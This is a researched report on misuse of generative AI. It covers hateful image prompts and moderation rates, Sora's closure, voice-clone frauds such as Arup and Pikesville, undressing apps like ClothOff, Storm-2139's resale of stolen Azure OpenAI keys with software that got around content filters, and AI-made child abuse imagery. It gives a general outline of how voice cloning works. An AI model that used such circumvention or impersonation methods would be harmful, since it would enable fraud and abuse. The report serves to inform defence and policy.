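The raters judged 46.0% of the 250 images made from hate prompts to be hateful, or 27.6% without those they considered only mildly hateful. Counting the mildly hateful images, the share ranged from 28% for Stable Diffusion XL to 70% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, though each model made only 50 of the images. The unaltered news captions produced hateful images 2% of the time.

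The raters agreed less about hate (an agreement score of 0.61) than about sex or violence (about 0.85 for each). They disagreed, for example, about a picture of a rally with British flags. All eight raters were of Greek cultural background, and people elsewhere might recognise different symbols.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues then ran the images through moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 4.3% of the hateful images and Amazon's flagged 6.8%. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 56%, but more than three-quarters of all the images it flagged were not hateful. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI and Google because their tools had no specific category for hate, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. Programs that distinguish AI images from photographs did worse on the most extreme images unless they had been trained on similar material.

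The 40% and 46% figures aren't comparable because ADL counted how often a commercial service failed to refuse, while Giakoumoglou and colleagues removed the external filters and counted how often the resulting images were hateful.

Both tests show that people can get hateful output without much effort. ADL's also shows that companies can block more of it, since Sora 2 refused 30 requests that Sora 1 had accepted. Neither test shows how many people make such requests or whether anyone would watch the results. The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When AFP's reporters asked four popular AI tools, including ChatGPT and Grok, for pictures of European capitals in 2050, they mostly got positive ones, Malpas writes.

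### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, the tool that had refused the most requests in ADL's test. Two months later, CyberWell presented the closure as a consequence of abuse, saying in a press release that OpenAI shut the tool down "following widespread misuse". But in the full report that the release promoted, CyberWell described the closure as part of "a broader business decision".

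OpenAI's own explanation matches the report. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson mentions the company's focus and the growing demand for computing power, and says the Sora team will work on simulating the physical world for robotics, but doesn't mention misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

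OpenAI may not have given all its reasons for closing Sora, and abuse may have contributed indirectly. After criticism of celebrity deepfakes, OpenAI stopped users from copying famous people's faces and voices without their consent. That reduced interest in the app, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). A less popular app is harder to justify when computing power is scarce. But there is no evidence that antisemitic or racist videos led to the decision. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April but scheduled access for outside software developers to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. If OpenAI had been closing Sora mainly to stop abuse, it probably would not have left that access open for another five months.

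## A school principal and an engineering firm impersonated with cloned voices and faces

Impersonation relies on a real person whose voice or face the audience already trusts, whereas the hateful videos in the previous section mostly showed people who don't exist. In January 2024, a fake recording wrecked the reputation of a school principal in Maryland. The same month, fraudsters posing as colleagues on a video call took about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges over a long series of similar frauds.

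| Field | Pikesville High School | Arup | US charges of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director | Unknown fraudsters | Allegedly Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan, Guy Sheetrit and others |
| Target | Eric Eiswert, the principal | Arup, through a finance worker in Hong Kong | Companies, through staff who could approve large payments |
| Output | Audio of racist and antisemitic remarks | Video call with a fake finance chief and other fake colleagues | Calls in the voices, and sometimes with the faces, of chief executives and lawyers |
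| Production route | Probably a plain request to a public voice-cloning service | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spread | Email to staff, then social media | Private | Private; thousands of companies targeted |
| How it came to light | The principal's denial, then a police investigation | The worker checked with head office | An indictment made public on 5 November 2026 |
| Attribution | Fairly firm: a conviction, but no admission | None for the people; police account for the method | Allegations that no court has tested |

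### The recording at Pikesville High School

On 17 January 2024 a clip began circulating in which Eiswert seemed to be complaining in private about Black students and their test-taking abilities. The voice also disparaged Jewish people and two teachers, Fortune (2024) reported from the charging documents. According to those documents, the clip was first emailed to a few staff members, one of whom forwarded it to a student likely to spread it quickly. It soon appeared on an Instagram account about crime in Baltimore with 261,000 followers (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*).

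Angry callers flooded the school, according to Price (2024), and it needed extra police and counsellors. Eiswert received threats of violence. The school system removed him from the school temporarily, as GZERO Media reported. (Caplin News, a student publication, wrote that he was fired, which seems to be a mistake.)

WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending* reports that Eiswert insisted from the start that the recording was AI-generated and named Darien as the likely culprit. A principal who really had made the remarks could have offered the same defence, and police took 99 days to announce that Eiswert was right.

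The Baltimore County Police Department's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024) describes the forensic evidence. Detectives first consulted an analyst under contract to the FBI, who found traces of AI-generated content. According to the charging documents, someone had apparently edited the clip afterwards and added background noise to make it more realistic. A second analyst, at the University of California, Berkeley, also concluded that the recording wasn't authentic. That opinion alone would not prove the use of AI, because someone can also fake a recording by splicing genuine ones.

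Investigators also linked the Los Angeles home of Darien's grandmother to the email account that sent the clip, Caplin News reported. He had allegedly used the school district's network to reach OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat, according to Michigan Public (2024). But in January 2024, neither Bing Chat nor any OpenAI product open to the public could copy a particular person's voice, so the visits don't show how he made the audio. He could have used a chatbot to write the words or to look for a cloning service.

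Police believe the motive was retaliation. Eiswert was looking into possible misuse of school money, including $1,900 that police say Darien paid his roommate under the pretence that the roommate was coaching the girls' soccer team. The two men had also discussed Darien's poor performance and whether the school would renew his contract.

Officers arrested Darien on 25 April 2024 as he tried to board a flight to Houston. According to The Baltimore Banner, airport staff had stopped him over a gun and then found that there was a warrant for his arrest. Police said they didn't know whether he was fleeing. He faced charges of theft, stalking, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness.

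A year later he accepted a plea deal on a single misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail, Newsday reported. He entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that the evidence is enough to convict without admitting guilt, though WMAR's report calls it a guilty plea. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was already in custody in a separate federal case. The offence concerns the disruption at the school, so it would have applied equally to a hoax made without AI, and it doesn't treat the damage to Eiswert as a crime in itself.

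### How voice cloning works

A voice-cloning system first learns to produce speech from many hours of recordings of many people. It can then copy a new person's voice from a short sample, because it can already pronounce words and needs the sample only for how that person sounds.

In one common design, a program called an encoder reduces the sample to a list of numbers that represents the speaker's pitch, tone and similar traits. A second program predicts a spectrogram from these numbers and the text to be spoken. The spectrogram shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A third program turns the spectrogram into audio. Engineers say the sample "conditions" the speech generator, meaning that the same text with a different sample comes out in a different voice.

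Some newer systems work more like a chatbot. They convert the sample into a series of sound codes and predict which codes would follow if the same speaker read the new text. In 2023 Microsoft researchers showed that a model called VALL-E could make a recognisable copy of a voice from three seconds of speech, though longer and cleaner samples usually give better results.

Both methods start from written text, which suits a recording like the one at Pikesville. A fraudster who has to answer questions on a live call can use voice conversion, which changes one person's speech into another's voice while keeping the words and timing. Similar software can put a copied face over the caller's own on video, or alter the lips in existing footage to match new audio.

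A voice sample is usually easy to get. Executives speak at conferences and in recorded interviews, and a principal may appear in school videos or leave recorded messages for parents. Anyone can download these recordings without the speaker knowing. Commercial cloning services cost a few dollars a month, so almost anyone can make a passable copy of a semi-public person's voice.

### The video call at Arup

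Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud at a briefing in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. In mid-January a finance worker in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the worker suspected phishing.

The fraudsters overcame that suspicion by inviting the worker to a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several other colleagues. The worker then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The episode lasted about a week.

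The transfers are the best-established part of the Arup case, since banks keep records of them. Arup has confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, and said that nobody had broken into its systems. Much less is known about how the fraudsters made the video.

Baron Chan, the senior officer at the briefing, said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real employees in advance and used AI to add fake voices. He said everyone on the call except the worker was fake. The participants asked the worker for a self-introduction but otherwise hardly interacted. They gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly. The fraudsters then kept contacting the worker by message, email and one-to-one calls.

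That behaviour fits a recording, which couldn't have answered an unexpected question. It would also fit a live face-swap whose operators wanted to end the call before anyone noticed a flaw. The police explanation is more likely, because it is much easier to prepare several fakes beforehand than to run them live at the same time. It is still an inference, and police did not name a tool or a suspect at the briefing.

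### A fake chief executive, then a fake lawyer

The frauds alleged in the American indictment relied less on a single impressive call than the Arup fraud did. Prosecutors in New York allege that three men and their accomplices took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* adds that they targeted thousands of companies. The alleged scheme began months after Arup lost its money, and none of the victims described so far is an engineering firm.

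The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that Soall was arrested in Spain on 17 June, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. Extradition requests are pending. "Super intelligence" is an odd name for the technology, because researchers normally use the term for AI that far exceeds human ability, which copying a voice does not require. The indictment refers simply to artificial intelligence, as Brinsa notes in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*.

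Brinsa, who writes a blog about AI failures, describes one attempt from the indictment. On 8 October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank received an email, purportedly from the chief executive, about a deal the employee now needed to join. It came through an electronic signature service with a confidentiality agreement attached, and it included the name of an outside lawyer to call.

The group then usually tried to get the employee on a phone or video call with the fake chief executive, who referred the employee to a lawyer. Another member of the group played the lawyer and eventually told the employee where to send the money. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, so an employee who searched for the name would find a genuine profile.

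Soall allegedly played mostly British lawyers and kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". If the employee asked who else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the scripted answer was that nobody had yet and that the chief executive had expected the question. An employee who then went to a colleague would seem to be disobeying the boss.

Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate the lawyers as well as the executives. The AI probably mattered much less for the lawyers, since an accountant who has never spoken to a particular lawyer can't tell whether the voice is right, and a confident accomplice with a script would be enough.

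The employee at the investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it, for reasons the indictment doesn't give. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, argues that companies should therefore rely on payment checks, such as calling back on a number they already hold, rather than train staff to spot fakes. Heaton's consultancy sells advice of this kind, but the Arup case supports the argument, because the worker there suspected fraud until the video call.

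Six other companies lost the following amounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), which summarises the full announcement:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
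| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These losses come to $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total, and the announcement doesn't identify who lost the rest. The money went to accounts in at least nine countries, and the group then converted it into cryptocurrency. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly handled the laundering.

The men face up to 104 years in prison, according to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026). ABC News gives a maximum of 20 years, the limit for each of the most serious counts. Heaton reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement doesn't name a tool or describe how the imitation worked, so outsiders can't yet judge how much of the $129 million depended on AI.

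### How investigators decide that AI was used

A suspicious recording may be genuine, edited together from real speech, performed by a mimic or made with a cloned voice. An investigator has to rule out the first three explanations before concluding that AI was used.

Analysts can examine the audio for abrupt joins, missing breaths, unnaturally even rhythm, or background noise that changes between words. They want the original file because social media sites compress uploads, which removes fine detail. Added noise, as in the Pikesville clip, can hide the same clues. Automatic detectors can help, but they are trained on the output of known generators and may miss audio from new ones, so a single detector's score is weak evidence.

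Traces of how someone made the file, such as a cloning company's records or drafts on a suspect's computer, are usually better evidence. A confession can also settle the question, as when the magician who made the voice for the Biden robocall told reporters about it. The public evidence that Darien was behind a fake at Pikesville is strong, but the evidence of how he made it is somewhat less complete.

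Live calls are harder to investigate because often nobody records them. If the fraudsters leave no files behind, investigators may have only the victim's memory that the caller sounded like the boss, and a good mimic on a poor phone line could have sounded like the boss too. For video calls, investigators can search for public footage with the same clothes, background and movements. Finding a match would support an explanation like the one Chan gave for Arup.

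### What the official fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of the total losses.

The table compares IC3's totals for the main types of crime with the AI figures that PPC Land took from the FBI's annual report. In "business email compromise", criminals pose as a boss or supplier to trick a company into paying, so this category is the closest match to the frauds described above.

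| Type of complaint, 2025 | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |

Most of the AI-related losses therefore came from investment scams rather than from scammers impersonating bosses. People also lose money to calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, but that sum covers all kinds of scams, not just these calls.

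IC3's analysts label a complaint as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. The figures therefore depend on what victims noticed or suspected, with no forensic check. They leave out victims who never realised that a voice was cloned and include those who wrongly blamed AI. They might also include people who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme, even if the criminals used no AI.

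The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion shows how many victims fail to notice AI, but this doesn't follow because many of the other investment frauds may not have involved AI.

The November indictment is better evidence of an undercount. If the alleged $129 million was spread evenly over the 20 months, it comes to about $77 million a year, more than twice the $30 million IC3 recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The comparison is rough because some victims were outside the United States and may never have reported to the FBI. But a single group could hardly have exceeded the national figure by so much if that figure were nearly complete.

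Heaton cites figures from the banking association UK Finance, whose members' customers lost £3.3 million to fraudsters posing as chief executives in the first half of 2026, more than double the earlier figure. UK Finance doesn't count cases involving AI separately, so cloned voices may explain all of the increase or very little of it.

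## Sellers of abusive images: undressing apps and the Storm-2139 network

People who want a fake nude of a classmate or a film star can buy the means without knowing how to make one. Operators of undressing apps make the fake from a photograph the customer uploads. Members of Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft sued in December 2024, allegedly used credentials stolen from Microsoft's customers to sell access to a mainstream image generator. The two trades differ mainly in who controlled the model, which largely determined who could stop them.

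ClothOff is probably the best-documented undressing app. Newspapers in Britain and Germany have investigated it, and San Francisco's city attorney and a New Jersey teenager have each sued over it.

| Field | ClothOff | Storm-2139 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The app's operators, and customers who upload photographs | Alleged developers, resellers and users in several countries |
| Target | Women and girls, often people the customer knows | Mostly celebrities, whom Microsoft has not named |
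| Output | Fake nudes made from ordinary photographs | Thousands of images, including sexual images of real people |
| Production route | Purpose-built app, probably running an open-weight model | Stolen and resold access to a commercial service |
| Spread | Private at first; pupils then shared some images on Snapchat | Unknown |
| How it came to light | Complaints from girls and parents, then press investigations | Microsoft noticed misuse of its customers' credentials |
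| Attribution | Lawyers have named a company and two people; no court has ruled on the claims | Microsoft has named four people; no court has tested the evidence at trial |

### The people behind ClothOff

The New Jersey girl, then 17, sued in October 2025. According to Indicator, the defendants are AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, siblings from Minsk, Belarus. Her lawyers say the siblings developed ClothOff and oversee it. The Guardian investigation *Revealed* (Safi, Atack and Kelly, 2024) had already linked them to the app. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reports that even finding the defendants has been difficult.

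The German magazine Der Spiegel, helped by a former employee, identified four people it believed were involved with ClothOff. *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* reports that a man who called himself Elias and claimed to speak for ClothOff said he knew none of them. But soon after the reporters made contact, ClothOff took down a database they had asked about, which suggests they had found the right organisation.

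Der Spiegel also found evidence that ClothOff owns at least ten other undressing services. The New Jersey girl's lawyers allege that several services use ClothOff's software to make their pictures. If both claims are right, ClothOff owns or supplies many services that appear to be independent.

ClothOff told Fox News that nobody can use its service to make sexual images of children, and that it blocks attempts to undress people who have not consented. The second claim is hard to believe, since a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented.

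### Advertising, payment and hosting

ClothOff's operators have advertised on popular websites. The girl's lawyers included a November 2023 TikTok advertisement in their complaint, according to local radio station New Jersey 101.5. 404 Media's *Pornhub's Nonconsensual 'Nudify' Ad* describes a sponsored video by the site's most popular performer, who had almost two million subscribers. A later plan to expand ClothOff internationally relied on Reddit and targeted men aged 16 to 35. Elias denied that the plan involved celebrity influencers.

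The makers of CrushAI, a rival group of apps, depended on advertising on Meta's platforms. In early 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* reported that they were buying thousands of explicit advertisements there. Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline HK Limited, that June. *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025), by the investigative group Bellingcat, describes how the advertisers had used fake Facebook profiles to get past Meta's moderators. It also reports that the app stores listed one of the apps as a chat product offering "emotional support". Bellingcat found two more Hong Kong companies connected to the apps.

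Search engines also bring in customers. Google promised in 2024 to remove links to undressing services or rank them lower in its results, but a Danish nonprofit found it was failing to do so, according to The Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women.

Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that ClothOff took payment by disguising its sales as purchases of downloadable game content on G2A, an online marketplace for video games. G2A suspended the sellers and said it would report them to the authorities. The companies connected with the sellers' accounts were registered in several countries, including the United States and New Zealand.

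The sites also depend on well-known technology companies. Indicator analysed 85 undressing websites in 2025 and found that 62 got hosting or content delivery from large providers. Thred, a news site, names Google, Amazon and Cloudflare among the companies serving the sites.

### Estimates of traffic and income

Nobody outside the trade has seen its accounts, so every figure for income is an estimate.

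| Source | What it covers | Traffic | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | ClothOff's main website, October 2025 | 1.98 million visits | No estimate |
| Indicator | 85 undressing websites, 2025 | 18.5 million visitors a month | Up to $36 million a year |
| Tech Transparency Project, early 2026 | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's | 705 million downloads | $117 million in total |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | Apps that its researchers found through store searches | 483 million downloads | $122 million in total |

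The number for ClothOff comes from Indicator's review of the trade in 2025. ClothOff's main site seems to have had roughly a tenth of the traffic of all 85 websites, though the comparison is inexact because one figure counts visits and the other counts visitors. Thred gives the 18.5 million as a six-month total, but Indicator reported it as a monthly average. Neither the 18.5 million nor the $36 million includes sales through the messaging service Telegram, where ClothOff also operates. Der Spiegel put ClothOff's budget at about $3 million, which Elias disputed.

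The app store totals come from *Broken Promises* and *Dangerous by Design*, two reports by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. The totals are a poor guide to the amount of abuse because the researchers counted every download of any app that could undress a woman in a photograph, including apps with other uses. Income works out at 17 cents per download in the first report and 25 cents in the second, so most people who downloaded these apps probably paid nothing, and many may never have used them to undress anyone. The reports do show that Apple and Google steered people towards such apps by running advertisements for them and suggesting related search terms, and that both companies took a share of the revenue.

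The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) writes that links advertising undressing apps have risen by more than 2,400% over the past two years. This figure is probably out of date, because the analysis company Graphika published a matching one in December 2023, for growth on Reddit and X between 2022 and 2023.

### Pupils as customers

In September 2023 a 14-year-old girl in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, showed her mother, Miriam al-Adib, a fake explicit picture of herself. According to the New Jersey complaint, someone had used ClothOff to make such images of 21 girls in the town, aged 11 to 17. In 2024 a Spanish youth court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation.

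The New Jersey girl says that a classmate took a beach photograph of her from Instagram and used ClothOff to make a fake nude from it. Pupils then shared fake pictures of her and other girls on Snapchat. She first sued over the classmate's conduct, partly to find out which images existed. But her claims relied on child pornography laws, and her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that people invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, which made it harder to find out what had happened.

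Similar cases have occurred elsewhere:

- In Texas, a classmate used AI to make explicit images of Elliston Berry, then 14. She later testified before Congress, as Court Watch, a newsletter about court records, recounts.
- In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a pupil made fake nudes of a girl from a class photograph, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*.
- At a private school in Pennsylvania, boys allegedly made hundreds of images of at least 59 girls. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in June 2026, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

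Two American surveys suggest that such images are no longer rare in schools. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, found in a survey published in 2025 that about one in eight teenagers knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. About 2% of the young people surveyed admitted to making one, which is probably an underestimate because people tend to under-report their own misconduct. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, found that 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. An entire school can know of the same picture, so this figure does not show how many students are victims.

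School cases may also give a misleading idea of the typical customer. Pupils share the pictures with people who know the girl, so she finds out and her parents complain. A 30-year-old man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself will probably never appear in a record. ClothOff's marketing plan mostly targeted adults.

### Why the apps run on open-weight models

The operator of an undressing app needs a model that will fulfill every customer's request, and a commercial service may refuse some. Running an open-weight model avoids those refusals and the commercial service's per-picture fee. The operator can also train the model further on pornography, which the training data of ordinary image generators contains little of if their developers filtered it.

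The available evidence supports this explanation. In 2023 Graphika traced the rise of undressing services to free open-source image models, which produced more realistic pictures than older deepfake software (Fortune, 2023). Some services charged $9.99 a month. Li and colleagues found that the known tools for fake nudes all ran on open-source models. Writing about the American prosecution of a man named Strahler, Court Watch noted the explicit content and the large number of models he had used, and thought he had probably sought out models made for adult content rather than those of the major AI companies.

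But ClothOff hasn't disclosed its model, so its use of an open-weight one is only a likely guess.

It is legally unsettled whether the developer of a freely available model shares responsibility for what others do with it. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes a lawsuit that may test this. The plaintiffs say people used tools from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to make explicit images of them as children.

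### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was making prohibited images with its customers' API keys. An API key is a long string of characters that a customer's software sends to prove it is allowed to use an online service. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December and identified some of them two months later. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out how the business allegedly worked:

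1. Members of the network stole keys from several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.
2. They supplied a simple program in which a user could describe a picture without writing any code.
3. Their relay server passed the request to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's business customers use OpenAI's models. The stolen key made the request look like a customer's own.
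4. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, made the picture, and the relay server sent it back to the user.

The network's software also helped users get around the filters meant to block harmful images.

In the complaint, Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys, but its announcement from the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), states that they collected exposed credentials from public sources. This is plausible for many of the thefts, since programmers sometimes publish code without removing the key.

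Microsoft divides the Storm-2139 network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels; and users, who made the pictures. It named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's announcement calls all four "primary developers", but its diagram shows Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. The roles probably overlapped, since Microsoft alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the source code of the program users typed into.

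Microsoft sued seven users, whom it knows only by alias or country. It accuses four of making sexual images of celebrities, but found no sign that the other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, had made anything prohibited. These three may have just wanted to use an expensive AI service without paying for it.

Microsoft alleges that the network made "thousands of harmful images" but doesn't say how many were sexual or how many people they showed. An email from an unknown sender to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that some of the emails they received came from members of the network trying to shift the blame. Other AI companies may also have been victims. Microsoft says several defendants had tools for reaching those companies' services, and that Yuen had what looked like stolen Google keys.

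The legal claims are for wrongs against Microsoft and concern hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. The celebrities are not parties to the case, and Microsoft has withheld their names to protect their privacy. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI among those harmed and not as a developer, although OpenAI's model made the pictures.

### What became of the network

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the court let Microsoft seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme. When the case became public in January 2025, members blamed one another online, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of deterrence. It shows that the members were alarmed, but Microsoft has published no figures on whether the abuse fell.

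In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to American and foreign police. The Record reported that Microsoft withheld the names of two suspects in Illinois and Florida because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026, mentions arrests or prison sentences for members of some other networks, but for Storm-2139 it mentions only seized domains.

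### Who could have cut off the supply

Microsoft was well placed to stop Storm-2139 because every picture came from its computers. It keeps requests and pictures for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and it can disable a stolen key. Its customers could have acted earlier by guarding their keys better. Microsoft sued about five months after discovering the thefts, and the lawsuit was most useful for identifying the people involved and closing their website.

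If ClothOff runs its own copy of an open-weight model, no outside company can switch that model off. App stores, advertising platforms, search engines, payment companies and hosting firms can only make the service harder to find, pay for or keep online. Hosting firms have the most direct control, but an operator can move to another host.

Undressing apps have often survived or returned after removal. Apple and Google took ClothOff out of their stores, and most social platforms banned it, but TechCrunch reported that people could still reach it on the web and through Telegram. The former employee told Der Spiegel that the operators seemed "unimpressed" by San Francisco's lawsuit and had bought other undressing apps. The app stores removed some of the apps the Tech Transparency Project had listed in early 2026, but by April its researchers could again find undressing apps through simple searches.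 The researchers don't say how many were the same products under new names, so some may be new apps from competitors.

Legal pressure has had some effect. San Francisco's city attorney reported in 2025 that ten of the 16 websites in the lawsuit had gone offline or become unavailable in California. But at the end of that year, Indicator judged that undressing services were "as entrenched as ever". Weeks later, X users could get similar images from Grok for free.

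### New laws on images and tools

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Before the removal duty began, Indicator expected it to help because an earlier audit had found that X consistently removed intimate images after copyright complaints. But Indicator also noted that victims have to find and report the pictures, and that images of people in bikinis might not qualify. Platforms also have nothing to remove until an undressing app's customer posts the picture, because the app sends it to that customer privately.

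The best-known enforcement so far concerns websites that publish fakes. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized sites carrying fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026)). The sites were CFAKE and SOCFAKE, and the operation led to an arrest in France (PulseAugur's *DOJ takes down deepfake sites under new federal law*). In September Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 more sites, which showed about 1,200 people (gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026)). These seizures took down many pictures but did not remove the tools used to make them, and they don't show how well the 48-hour rule works.

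Minnesota went further and banned the undressing technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is scathing about Musk but agrees that the law is badly drafted and the free-speech challenge is good.

The European Union added undressing tools to the practices that its AI Act prohibits, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It is too early to see any effect. The ban lets regulators act before anyone shares a picture, but a seller with a shell company in the Caribbean can ignore a European fine more easily than a company with staff and customers in Europe.

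In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. An adult customer can therefore commit an offence even if nobody else sees the picture. The British government has announced plans to ban the supply of undressing tools. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the company behind one undressing site £50,000 for failing to check its visitors' ages, not for making fake nudes.

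## Sexual images of children made with AI

Pupils who use undressing apps on their classmates are often making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nearly everything known about AI-made CSAM comes from hotlines, police and courts. The most detailed figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British organisation that found criminal images on the dark web that were attributed to Grok.

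| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Actor | Lone offenders, sellers, blackmailers and pupils, mostly unidentified |
| Target | Children, nearly all of them girls; some are known victims of earlier abuse |
| Output | Realistic sexual images and videos |
| Production route | Privately run or adapted models; alteration of real photographs |
| Spread | Dark-web and ordinary websites, messaging apps; the IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025 |
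| How it came to light | Reports from the public, children and companies; analysts' own searches; police operations |
| Attribution | Fairly firm that AI was involved, where the IWF records it; usually none for the maker |

### How the IWF grades an image

IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a hotline with 17 analysts and 14 assessors. Members of the public send in web addresses, and children can report pictures of themselves. The analysts also search for material on their own initiative, which few hotlines worldwide have permission to do. The analysts decide whether each item is criminal under British law and try to get criminal material taken down.

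Assessors grade criminal images and videos by the most serious thing they show. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers the remaining indecent images. For most images, assessors also record each child's sex and estimated age. They record less for videos, partly to protect their own wellbeing. A separate team of five, under a different director, checks the assessments.

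Software then turns each graded file into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Technology companies use the IWF's list of hashes to block copies. But changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and this method can't block a new AI image until someone has found and graded it.

British law treats an AI-made sexual image of a child as a photograph if it looks like one. A different law bans cartoons and other non-photographic sexual images of children, and the IWF counts these separately.

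Analysts used to spot AI images by their polished, airbrushed look. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, that stopped working in 2025 because many AI images are now grainy and badly lit, like real photographs of abuse. Analysts now record an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata (hidden information stored in the file) indicates this. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) adds that experts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child and that the event never happened.

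This rule must miss some AI images, since a maker can remove the metadata and post the picture without comment. It could also occasionally count a real photograph that someone has passed off as AI-made.

### Fewer images in 2025, then many more

| Period | AI images | AI videos | Reports with realistic AI material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
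| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – | – |

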